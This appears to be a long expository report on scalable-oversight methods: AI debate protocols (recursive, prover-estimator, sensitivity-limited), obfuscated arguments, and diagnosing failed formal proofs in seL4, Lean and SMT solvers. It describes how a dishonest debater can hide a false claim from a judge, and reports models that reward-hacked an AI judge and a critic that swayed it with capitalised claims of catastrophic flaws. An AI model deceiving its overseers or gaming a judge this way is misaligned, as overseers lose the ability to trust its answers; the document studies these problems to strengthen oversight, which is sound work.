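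These studies don't report how often false and true claims contain one conspicuously bad part, so they can't confirm the ratio of 8.6. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to combine evaluation scores, cites a related 2024 finding by Jacovi and colleagues that a model's confidence in its least confident step predicts a reasoning failure better than any average over the steps. This fits the pattern in Ought's data, although a model's low confidence in a step is not the same as several people rejecting it.

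An overseer can also compare the verdict on the steps with a verdict on the whole. *Theoria* (2026) compared a system that checks informal reasoning step by step with two models that judged whole answers. All three were about equally precise, but they mostly made mistakes on different problems. Requiring answers to pass both the step-by-step check and one of the whole-answer judges raised the share of accepted answers that were correct by four to five points, to 95–96%, but fewer than half of the answers passed.

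## Whether an honest party can always supply an adequate split

In Ought's film-review experiment, 14 of the 24 true claims failed, even though the experts arguing for them knew they were true. More skilled experts with room for larger trees might have done better. But some true claims may have no split that a judge could check, however capable and honest the party defending them. Researchers have studied this possibility mostly through AI debate, because they can prove theorems about debate.

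### How AI debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. One system, usually called Alice, answers a question and defends the answer, while another, Bob, attacks it. A human judge, or an AI model standing in for one, decides who won, and training rewards the winner. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, training should favour honest answers.

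In recursive debate, the two sides keep splitting the dispute until the judge can settle what is left. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. Bob says one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes a step that calls a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge then only has to check which version is in use.

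The judge's share of the work can be very small. Suppose Alice's answer comes from a computation with about a million logic gates. She writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that is wrong. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read only 23 bits, 20 to identify the gate and three for its output and two inputs. But the paper's model gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds an error if there is one.

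Recursion is also supposed to help real debaters work within their limits. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes an AI system that answers questions using shortcuts it learned in training. Suppose it needs 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a human, so the full argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and she expands only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps in all. This works only if Bob knows which step to dispute.

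### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Beth Barnes and Christiano describe trials of recursive debate in which people argued about physics problems. The judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which ensured that the real problems would be hard for them. The debaters could dispute each other's subclaims or whether those subclaims supported the answer, so a missing side-warrant was open to attack.

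The rules still didn't stop dishonest debaters from splitting a false answer into so many plausible subclaims that their opponents couldn't find the error, even though they knew there was one. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit cryptography challenge number. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She divides the candidate factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to factor the number to say which. If he picks a range at random, Alice divides it into smaller ranges and he faces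 the same problem. Even if she started with a million ranges, each would contain more than 10^300 numbers.

Alice can also use a general recipe to defend any false statement F. She picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that F is true if A is. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Bob can't tell which unless he knows whether A is true. If Alice keeps splitting every claim in the same way, ten rounds in total produce 1,024 claims, of which only one is false.

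### What a clean check is worth

A judge who checks 10 of those 1,024 claims at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one. If the judge initially thinks the argument is as likely to be flawed as sound, finding no error in those 10 checks lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 49.8%.

The judge may learn just as little from Bob's failure to find a flaw. His failure is good evidence that there is no flaw only if he would probably have found one if it existed. If he finds such flaws nine times in ten, his failure lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 9%. If he is guessing, the chance hardly changes. The judge often can't tell which case applies, because the judge doesn't know how hard the subclaims are for the debaters.

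Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA-2048 example would defeat debate in practice, because an honest debater might be able to explain that factoring is much harder than checking a short proof about primality. Their physics arguments had no such obvious sign of difficulty. The honest arguments were also long, and an error in any one of many steps could make them fail. Two honest argument trees had around 30 steps each, even with less than half of each tree written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

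So the judge sees much the same thing in both cases, a complicated argument that Alice says is very unlikely to contain a flaw and Bob says probably contains one he can't locate. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes said she had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. But the judge would then reject honest arguments too, and she saw the problem as how to accept those without also accepting dishonest ones.

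One way to avoid this problem is to give up recursion. In a 2024 protocol called doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. An honest Bob can run the same computation and point to a step where hers differs. But in the example with the shortcuts, Alice has to write a million steps instead of 2,000. For many of the questions people most want to ask an advanced AI system, the full argument may be far too long to write.

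*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also explores a way to catch Alice pretending to know things. Bob multiplies two large primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He already knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy confidently says no when the answer is yes, Bob has shown that Alice makes such claims without being able to check them.

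But Bob can't always make up a problem to which he knows the answer. Sometimes he can scramble an answer of his choice with a cryptographic function and ask for the original. If the problem fixes what the scrambled output must look like, though, finding even one solved example is as hard as the problem itself. A reader also pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know". To hold that against Alice, the judge would need to know that Bob's problem was as hard as hers, and the post's author didn't know how to define that usefully.

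### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol that Brown-Cohen and Irving introduced in 2025 takes a different approach. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to give reasonable probabilities for where it might be. Alice is called the prover and Bob the estimator. In the corrected version of July 2026, a debate goes like this:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
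2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand says how their answers combine. She also bets that Bob's probability for the claim is too high or too low, or she declines to bet.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of answers is.
4. If Bob's new probabilities imply a different probability for the claim than he gave before, Alice gains or loses in proportion to the difference, depending on whether she bet in the right direction. Bob receives the opposite.
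5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it for higher stakes.
6. In the last round, the human judge's answer settles Alice's final bet.

Suppose Alice makes her false claim about RSA-2048 and divides the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048 into ten ranges. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, so exactly one range contains a prime factor. Bob says that Alice's claim is certainly false and that the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ranges. These statements are consistent, so Alice can't profit from a contradiction. Bob gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, so Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 of the stake nine times in ten and loses 0.9 of it one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing, even though Bob never found the factor.

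Now suppose that Alice is honest, and her claim is true because ten subclaims are all true. A dishonest Bob could give the same probabilities. He would be completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice could win back little by exposing him. The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her split is stable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number, ρ, where lower is better. A split is ρ-stable if the combined answer has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, so a 5% chance of error in each could add up to a 50% chance of error in the whole. If a claim needs only a majority of its subclaims to be true, and two thirds of them are, ρ is 4, so the same 5% adds up to at most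 20%.

They prove two guarantees:

- If an honest Alice has a ρ-stable split and can answer every subclaim in it, she can secure a certain minimum reward on average, whatever Bob does.
- If Alice is often dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below this minimum, and it needs only somewhat more computing power than hers. This holds even if her splits are unstable.

Honest debaters therefore need stability to win, but the overseer's safety doesn't depend on it. When Alice can't find a stable split, the protocol rejects her argument even if it is correct.

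The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs that strategy using the true answers, so training would have to find it some other way. The bound on the size of Bob's strategy also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

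Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have similar abilities. A much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. The main theorem of the 2025 version also had a mistake, which came from how that version defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed it.

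### Rejecting a split because it is too sensitive

The three researchers who fixed that mistake have also published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. In the version that Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe, Bob does not estimate any probabilities. The participants first agree on a rule for combining subclaims, a number of levels, and a limit on how sensitive a split may be. Alice answers the main question, and each level then works as follows:

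1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and answers each one. If her answers don't lead to her answer for the current claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the split. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with chances that come from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

At the bottom level, the human judge answers the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

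To calculate the sensitivity, Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more. The weights must add up to at least 1 in every group of subclaims that would change the conclusion if Alice were wrong about exactly that group. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. Mathematicians call this smallest total fractional block sensitivity, and it is the same as ρ in prover-estimator debate.

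These weights give Bob a fair chance of catching a lie. If Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, she must be wrong about some of the subclaims, and correcting those answers would change the conclusion. The subclaims she got wrong therefore form one of the groups whose weights add up to at least 1. If the total weight of all the subclaims is 4, Bob picks one of the wrong ones at least a quarter of the time. He can do this without knowing which ones are wrong or anything about the subject, as long as he understands how the subclaims combine.

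For example, suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a question support it, and Alice lists two thirds of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she listed. If Bob picks a paper from her list at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a wrong one, so the sensitivity is 4.

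Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. If she is wrong about one of them, the majority disappears. Each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50, and Bob might have only a 1/50 chance of picking the paper she is wrong about. If the limit is 4, Alice loses before Bob has to pick a paper.

The difference grows with each level. Suppose that whether a paper supports the claim depends on 99 smaller questions, and each of those on 99 more, with the same kind of split at all three levels. Bob has to pick a wrong subclaim three times in a row, so his guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate is 1 divided by the cube of the sensitivity. The judge can raise that chance by repeating the debate.

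| Split used at every level | Sensitivity | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is enough, and Alice claims two thirds | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| A majority is enough, and Alice claims 50 of 99 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

The tree has 970,299 questions at the bottom, so in the last case it would be quicker to check them all. Debate saves less than half of that work with the 50-of-99 split and more than 99.9% with the two-thirds split. With the two-thirds split, a judge who initially thought Alice was as likely to be lying as not would put the chance that she was lying at about 1% after she went 293 debates without a loss.

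This arithmetic assumes that the human judge never makes a mistake. If the judge gets 1% of the bottom questions wrong, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 debates. The judge could instead compare how often Alice loses with how often an honest Alice would, but that takes many more debates. The judges in Ought's experiment disagreed widely about single steps, so the real error rate may be higher than 1%.

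Li and colleagues' guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They hold for every question, not just on average. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other side does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's. But the new protocol doesn't cover any more questions. An honest Alice still needs a split with low sensitivity at every level and correct answers to all its subclaims.

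### Why a cleverer protocol would not help much

Li and colleagues prove that, under one important assumption, no protocol can safely accept any fragile arguments. This holds even when Bob is honest and helps the judge, the whole tree of subclaims is visible from the start, and the judge may question Alice without limit. The only thing nobody can look up is how a human would answer the questions at the bottom of the tree, and each answer takes one query.

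Suppose the tree has d levels and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. They show that someone could change some of the answers at the bottom so that the main claim goes from true to false, while a judge who makes m queries has at most an m/ρ^d chance of reaching a different verdict. To be right at least 90% of the time in both cases, the judge needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d queries. For three levels, this is 52 queries if the sensitivity is 4 and 100,000 if it is 50. Their own protocol needs more queries than this, but the number grows in nearly the same way, so there is little room to improve on it.

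The assumption is that human judgement is a black box. The judge can ask a person a question and get a yes or no, but can't use any knowledge of how the person reached the answer. Computer scientists have much more powerful methods for checking computations whose inner workings they know, such as the random-column test for a matrix product, which relies on the algebra of multiplication. Li and colleagues say that to apply such methods to human judgement, one would essentially have to "read the code" that implements it, which they think is implausible. They leave open whether a weaker departure from the black-box assumption would help.

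The limit also concerns the number of checks, which matters only when each check takes a lot of work. A mathematical proof is about as fragile as an argument can be, since one wrong step may ruin it. But Lean can check every step of a long proof with little effort, so there is no need to check only a sample of the steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol could require Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

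### True claims with no stable split

In these protocols, a fragile split is a formal reason to reject an argument. Bob doesn't have to show, or even suspect, that any subclaim is false. Li and colleagues defend this as natural where people have to make fuzzy judgements. They think we should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on every piece of evidence being right when people can only roughly assess each piece.

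But suspicion of an argument is different from evidence that its conclusion is false. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, the claim is true, but an honest Alice who reports this loses under a limit of 4. She could look for another split, perhaps one based on a few large studies instead of a count of papers. If she can't find one, she loses just as a liar with the same split would. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this is necessary because their protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments when the split is unstable.

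The rule could also conflict with good practice in safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of a safety case to be deductive, which usually means that the conclusion depends on every premise. Their software testing example has three subclaims and a side-warrant, so if we treat the conclusion as true only when all four are true, its sensitivity is 4. A step with 20 premises would have a sensitivity of 20. When an author writes down a missing assumption, the argument becomes clearer but also more sensitive by this measure. This is fine if reviewers plan to check every premise, as they would in an ordinary safety case, but it becomes a problem when there are too many premises and they hope to check only a sample.

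How much an overseer loses by refusing fragile arguments depends on how often honest parties can find stable ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved in 2025 that a stable argument exists whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence for each basic claim, but *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out that the result fails if the evidence is correlated. Brown-Cohen and Irving didn't claim to know whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

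Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol doesn't solve her original examples, and it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She thinks there are easy counterexamples to the idea that a compact and stable argument exists for whatever a debater knows. One is a model that has learned to translate between two languages without ever seeing translated text. It may identify a correct translation from patterns across millions of sentences, and have no short argument that the translation is right.

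But Barnes also said such cases might be rare. The honest debaters in her own trials may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. If so, some of the honest arguments that looked obfuscated in 2020 were just badly split. She would prefer a protocol that accepts a fragile argument when the debaters could easily have found any flaw in it. For instance, a mathematician who understands a proof can often tell quickly which lemma is wrong. Nobody in the discussion explained how the judge could verify that the debaters have this ability.

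An honest party therefore can't count on being able to supply an adequate split. The theorems guarantee success only to a party that already has a stable split. They also give no likelihood ratio, because they don't establish how often honest and dishonest parties end up with fragile splits. A dishonest Alice can always offer a stable split and lie about the subclaims. She then passes the sensitivity test, and only the random checks that follow could catch her.

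### Tests with language models

Li and colleagues' paper contains proofs but no experiments. Other researchers have trained language models to debate and got better results from simple debates than from recursive ones.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge without access to the correct answers. When the judge only graded solutions, the trained model learned to get high grades for wrong solutions, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate setup, where a critic also argued against each solution, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

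*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's summary of the work, reports, though, that in early runs without a word limit the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Even with limits of up to 150 words, it used capital letters and told the judge that solutions contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the limits may also prevent the critic from explaining subtle errors. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, found that debate helped only judges above a certain level of capability.

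These results are encouraging for debate as a training method, but they provide little evidence about splitting. Each of Kenton and colleagues' main debates consisted of one solution and one critique, and nobody divided the solution into subclaims or measured its sensitivity.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models judged the final subclaims. The training mostly failed. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without clearly improving, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50%.

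Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn in training, and say that scale alone does not explain it. Their evidence is weak. Models this small may be unable to split a claim sensibly under any rules, and Guan and Hou list model size among the likely causes. Training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days, so they couldn't easily try larger ones. They also kept the debates shallow and did not measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

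Jacob Pfau, a researcher in the discussion with Barnes, suggested a more direct way to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters, but not the judge, would see a textbook proof and argue about whether the textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the steps would not settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

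## Whether the cause of a failed split can be found

Engineers who prove programs correct often have to work out why a split failed, because a proof can fail whether or not the program is correct. Unlike most overseers, they can also run the program and see what it does.

### Proving a program piece by piece

A program consists largely of functions, which are named pieces of code that call one another. To prove a program correct, an engineer first writes a contract for each function. The contract has a precondition, which must be true when another function calls it, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition might be that the list isn't empty, and the postcondition might be that the result is in the list and no number in the list is larger.

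In modular verification, the engineer proves each function correct separately, relying on the contracts of the functions it calls rather than their code. Suppose f calls g. To verify f, the engineer assumes f's precondition and proves that g's precondition holds at the call. The engineer can then assume g's postcondition in proving f's postcondition. A separate proof shows that g meets its contract.

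Loops need contracts too, because the engineer usually can't say in advance how many times a loop will run. The main part of a loop's contract is its invariant, a statement that stays true from one pass to the next. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that goes through a list and keeps a running upper bound. The invariant is that the bound is at least as large as every number seen so far. A proof must show that the invariant holds before the first pass, that each pass preserves it, and that at the end of the list it implies the postcondition, which is that the bound is at least as large as every number in the list.

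The rule for combining these proofs is deductive, so if the tools are sound, a program that violates its specification can't pass every check. The only possible error is then a false alarm, in which a program that meets its specification fails a check. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 1 divided by the share of correct programs that fail.

### Three causes of the same failure

*Your Proof Fails?* (Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes three causes of a failed proof. The code and the specification may disagree because one of them contains an error. The contract of a loop or a called function may be too weak, meaning it is true but omits something the rest of the proof needs. Finally, the prover, the software that searches for the proof, may be unable to finish.

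The example is a short C program that works on lists of whole numbers. A valid list starts with 0, has no negative numbers, and never rises by more than 1 from one number to the next, so 0, 1, 1, 2 is valid and 0, 2 is not. The program turns each valid list into the next one in a fixed order. It finds the first number from the right that is no larger than its left neighbour, adds 1 to it, and calls a second function to set everything after it to 0. For example, it turns 0, 0, 1 into 0, 1, 0.

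As written, the program proves completely. One check is that adding 1 never produces a number too large for a C integer. Another is that the list is still valid up to the changed number when the program calls the second function, as that function's precondition requires. Petiot and colleagues then consider four mistakes:

| Mistake | Consequence | Cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting the precondition that the original list is valid | The specification now covers lists that the program can't handle | Code and specification disagree |
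| Adding 2 instead of 1 | The program turns 0, 0 into 0, 2 | Code and specification disagree |
| Writing in the loop's contract that the search may change the list | The prover has to allow for changes that the search never makes | The contract is too weak |
| Omitting a lemma that no number exceeds its position, counting from 0 | The prover can't rule out a number that is too large | The prover can't finish |

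The proof fails at one or both of the two checks in all four cases, although only one of the mistakes, adding 2, changes the code. The missing precondition, the weak loop contract and the missing lemma each make the check for overly large numbers fail. An engineer who saw only that failure would not know whether to look for a bug, rewrite a contract or help the prover.

The lemma is easy for a person to prove. The first number is 0 and each later one is at most 1 larger than the one before, so the number in position 5 can't exceed 5. But this argument uses induction, which the prover doesn't attempt by itself.

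### Finding the cause by testing

Petiot and colleagues built a tool that looks for the cause. It turns every precondition, postcondition and other annotation into code that checks it while the program runs. It then generates inputs that meet the main function's precondition and runs the program on them. If a check fails, the code and the specification disagree, and the engineer can use that input to see how. For the missing precondition, the failing input was a list containing a single negative number.

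If no check fails, the tool replaces loops and called functions with stand-ins that can do anything their contracts allow. A contract is too weak if a check fails with the stand-in but passes with the real code on the same input. In the example with the weak loop contract, the stand-in changed the list [0, 0] to [0, 97157], which the contract allowed but the real loop would never have done.

The tool tries the stand-ins one at a time and then all together, because some weaknesses appear only in combination. Suppose a function has to increase a number by at least 4, and it calls three others that each add 2. Their contracts guarantee only that each adds at least 1. If a stand-in replaces one of them, the total is still at least 5. If stand-ins replace all three, the guaranteed total is only 3 and the check fails. The program adds 6, so it meets the requirement, but the contracts are too weak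 to prove it.

The tool identifies the prover as the cause only if it has tried every path through the program in both stages without finding a failure. For the missing lemma, there were too many paths to try, so the result was "unknown". When the engineer limits the tests to lists with fewer than five numbers, the tool can try every path, and it identifies the prover as the cause. This makes it more likely that the prover is also the cause for longer lists, but doesn't prove it.

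Petiot and colleagues took 20 correct programs of 35 to 100 lines and made 928 altered versions, each with one change to the code or its specification. The prover verified 80 of these and failed on 848. Running the real code exposed a disagreement in 776 of the failures (91.5%). The stand-in stage produced a counterexample for 48 of the remaining 72, though some of these were disagreements that running the real code had missed, and 24 failures were left unexplained. The two stages together took 2.7 seconds per failure on average, compared with 13 seconds for the failed proof attempt.

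If such a tool finds no counterexample, that is strong evidence that the failure has some other cause. Suppose half of all failures come from a disagreement or a weak contract, and the tool finds 97% of those, about the share of failures it explained here. When it finds nothing, the chance that the failure came from either cause falls from 50% to about 3%.

But each altered version contained a deliberately planted error, so it isn't surprising that most failures came from real disagreements, and the 91.5% is no guide to everyday work. Petiot and colleagues also say that planted errors are a poor way to study failures caused by the prover, which they barely tested.

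### When rewording changes the answer

More recent work shows how often the prover causes the failure. Many verification tools rely on an SMT solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The tool gives the solver the assumptions and the negation of the claim to be proved. If the solver finds a contradiction, the proof succeeds. Engineers have long complained that solvers are unstable, meaning that a trivial change, such as renaming a variable, can make a successful proof fail.

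Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, traced some of this instability to a rule in the solver Z3. In one example, Z3 is given that f(x+1) is greater than f(x) for every x, that f(0) is positive and that f(3) is negative. It can find the contradiction by applying the first statement to 0, 1 and 2. To avoid applying such statements forever, it keeps a count for each new expression and stops at a limit, which is 3 in this example. If Z3 reaches f(2) in two ordinary steps, f(2) has a count of 2, which leaves one step for f(3). But another statement in the example also leads to f(2), in a single step that counts as 3. If Z3 reaches f(2) that way first, it can't take the last step and answers "unknown".

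So the answer could depend on the order in which the solver explored the problem. Cebeci and colleagues changed the way Z3 counts and compared the two versions on 55 queries from a collection known for instability. They ran each query in 100 forms that differed only in variable names, the order of the statements and the solver's random seed. The change reduced the number of queries that got a proof in some forms and "unknown" in others from 27 to 4, and "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29 out of 5,500. The programs behind the queries had not changed, so the failures that disappeared came from the solver. But timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779, so most of the failures remained.

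Because that collection consisted of known problem cases, it can't show how common instability is. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, sampled more widely and changed only the order of the statements. They ran about 60,000 reordered queries from two kinds of software analysis and a solver competition. They called a query unstable if its solving times varied by at least as much as their average, or if the solver finished some orderings within the time limit but not others. The share of unstable queries ranged from 0% to 29%, depending on the solver and the kind of query. Queries that took longer tended to be less stable. In some cases, the original order took nearly 16 minutes and the fastest reordering took almost no time.

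We can also calculate a false-alarm rate from Shah and colleagues' tests of several solvers. Their queries came from projects that engineers had already verified with Z3, so nearly all the statements to be proved were true. Other solvers often failed to prove them within 60 seconds. The last column assumes that solvers never prove a false statement.

| Statements to prove | Solver | True statements that failed | Likelihood ratio |
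|---|---|---|---|
| 4,086 from four projects | cvc5 | 4.7% | 21 |
| The same 4,086 | Alt-Ergo | 17.2% | 5.8 |
| Very large ones from another project | Alt-Ergo | 77.3% | 1.3 |
| The same very large ones | cvc5 | 91.0% | 1.1 |

With cvc5, a failed proof is a strong warning sign on the first set of statements and almost useless as one on the second. An overseer can measure this difference by giving the checker statements already known to be true, but nobody could tell it from the failure alone. Z3 failed on only 0.2% of the first set and 3.2% of the second, but those figures make it look more reliable than it is, because developers would have rewritten any statement that Z3 couldn't prove.

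### What failed proofs found in seL4

The case for taking failed proofs seriously is also strong. The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, is small, at about 8,700 lines of C. The computer scientist Gerwin Klein (2009) describes how a team proved that this code matches an abstract specification, working in two stages with a more detailed specification in between.

In the first stage, the proof led to about 500 changes in the two specifications. About half fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as missing checks on what a user could enter, and the rest made the proof easier. In the second stage, which compared the C code with the detailed specification, the team found 144 defects and made 54 other changes to the code only to make the proof easier. Before that, student projects and work on a version for another processor had found only 16 defects. Many of the defects had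 simple causes but could crash the kernel or make it insecure. For example, one piece of hardware returned a special value to signal that no interrupt was active, and one line of code checked for the wrong value.

If we count each defect as one change, about half of the changes in the first stage and 73% in the second fixed real faults. A single failed proof attempt was probably much weaker evidence of a fault than these figures suggest, because they leave out every failure that the team resolved by improving only the proof. There must have been many such failures, since a proof fails even on correct code until someone thinks of the invariants it needs. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and proving them took about 80% of the effort in the first stage.

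AI systems may soon provide better data, because they can attempt far more proofs than people can. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow that produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing codebases and found bugs in a drone autopilot. To estimate a likelihood ratio, someone would also have to record how many of the workflow's failed proofs concerned correct code.

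### Whether hard proofs predict defects

A proof that succeeds only after a long struggle might also be a warning, although existing measurements link difficulty mainly to size. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) examined 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large projects and found that proof length grows with the square of the statement's size. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, add that the work grows in proportion to proof length. A statement that involves twice as many definitions should therefore take about four times as much work.

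The pattern is much weaker when the researchers include definitions that the proof never uses. A later study found it in only about 50 of about 200 collections of proofs, although software proofs fitted it best. Klein and colleagues also point out that no such formula would have predicted how long Fermat's Last Theorem would take to prove, since its statement is very short.

Difficulty also depends on how strongly the parts interact. When the seL4 team added a system call that combined several existing ones, updating the proof took less than a week. Adding a new way for programs to reply to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took about a year of one person's work because the feature broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

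Difficulty and defects may still be linked. All 15,018 lemmas are true and have finished proofs, so they can't show whether a false statement of the same size would have taken longer. They do show that sound work varies enormously in difficulty, so an overseer should compare a hard case with others of similar size and complexity before treating the difficulty as suspicious.

### A complete proof can leave out what matters

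When a proof is finished, there is no failure to diagnose, but the program can still have a fault. In *Lean*, a set of slides from March 2026, de Moura announced that a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in the language Lean and proved the result correct for "every possible input." One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than about one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. Lean checked every step of the proof.

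The theorem covers less than the word "correct" suggests. On its own, it would also be true of a program that left every file uncompressed. It also covers only compressed data the program itself produced, whereas an attacker can send the program anything.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer asked an AI agent to attack the new library. The agent ran the library on more than 105 million generated inputs and found no memory faults in the Lean code. But a 156-byte archive with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The code that reads archives used the stated size without checking it, and nobody had proved anything about that code. The agent also found a memory bug in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assume is correct.

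The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked as a valid proof. For one strange input, Lean's logical definition of a text function gave an empty string while the compiled version gave the whole text, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. The trick works only if the proof relies on compiled code, which a reader can discover by having Lean list the proof's assumptions. Lean's developers fixed the bug within days. Such bugs are a much smaller worry than a badly chosen theorem, because people can recheck a proof with different software, but every checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

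Mistakes in formal statements can be hard to spot. In the Lean Zulip chat archive (2026), one participant argued that a formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem used in a claimed solution was wrong. He remembered its source as mostly AI-generated.

The seL4 team reduced this risk by proving properties of the specification itself. It runs to nearly 5,000 lines, too many for anyone to be sure that all of them describe what users want. Klein and colleagues report that the team later proved the specification guarantees integrity, meaning that no component can change data without permission. It is much easier to judge whether users want integrity than whether they want everything in the specification.

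### Safety claims that nobody can test by running them

The stand-in test is the easiest part of this diagnosis to apply to safety claims, because it doesn't require the real component. Reviewers already do much the same when they look for a missing side-warrant. Numerical claims can fail in the same way as the three functions that each add 2. Suppose three teams each show that their part of a system has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, and the total has to stay below 2 in 10,000. The three limits add up to 3 in 10,000, so the argument fails. If the real risk of each part is only 1 in a million, the teams need to prove tighter limits but don't need to make the system safer.

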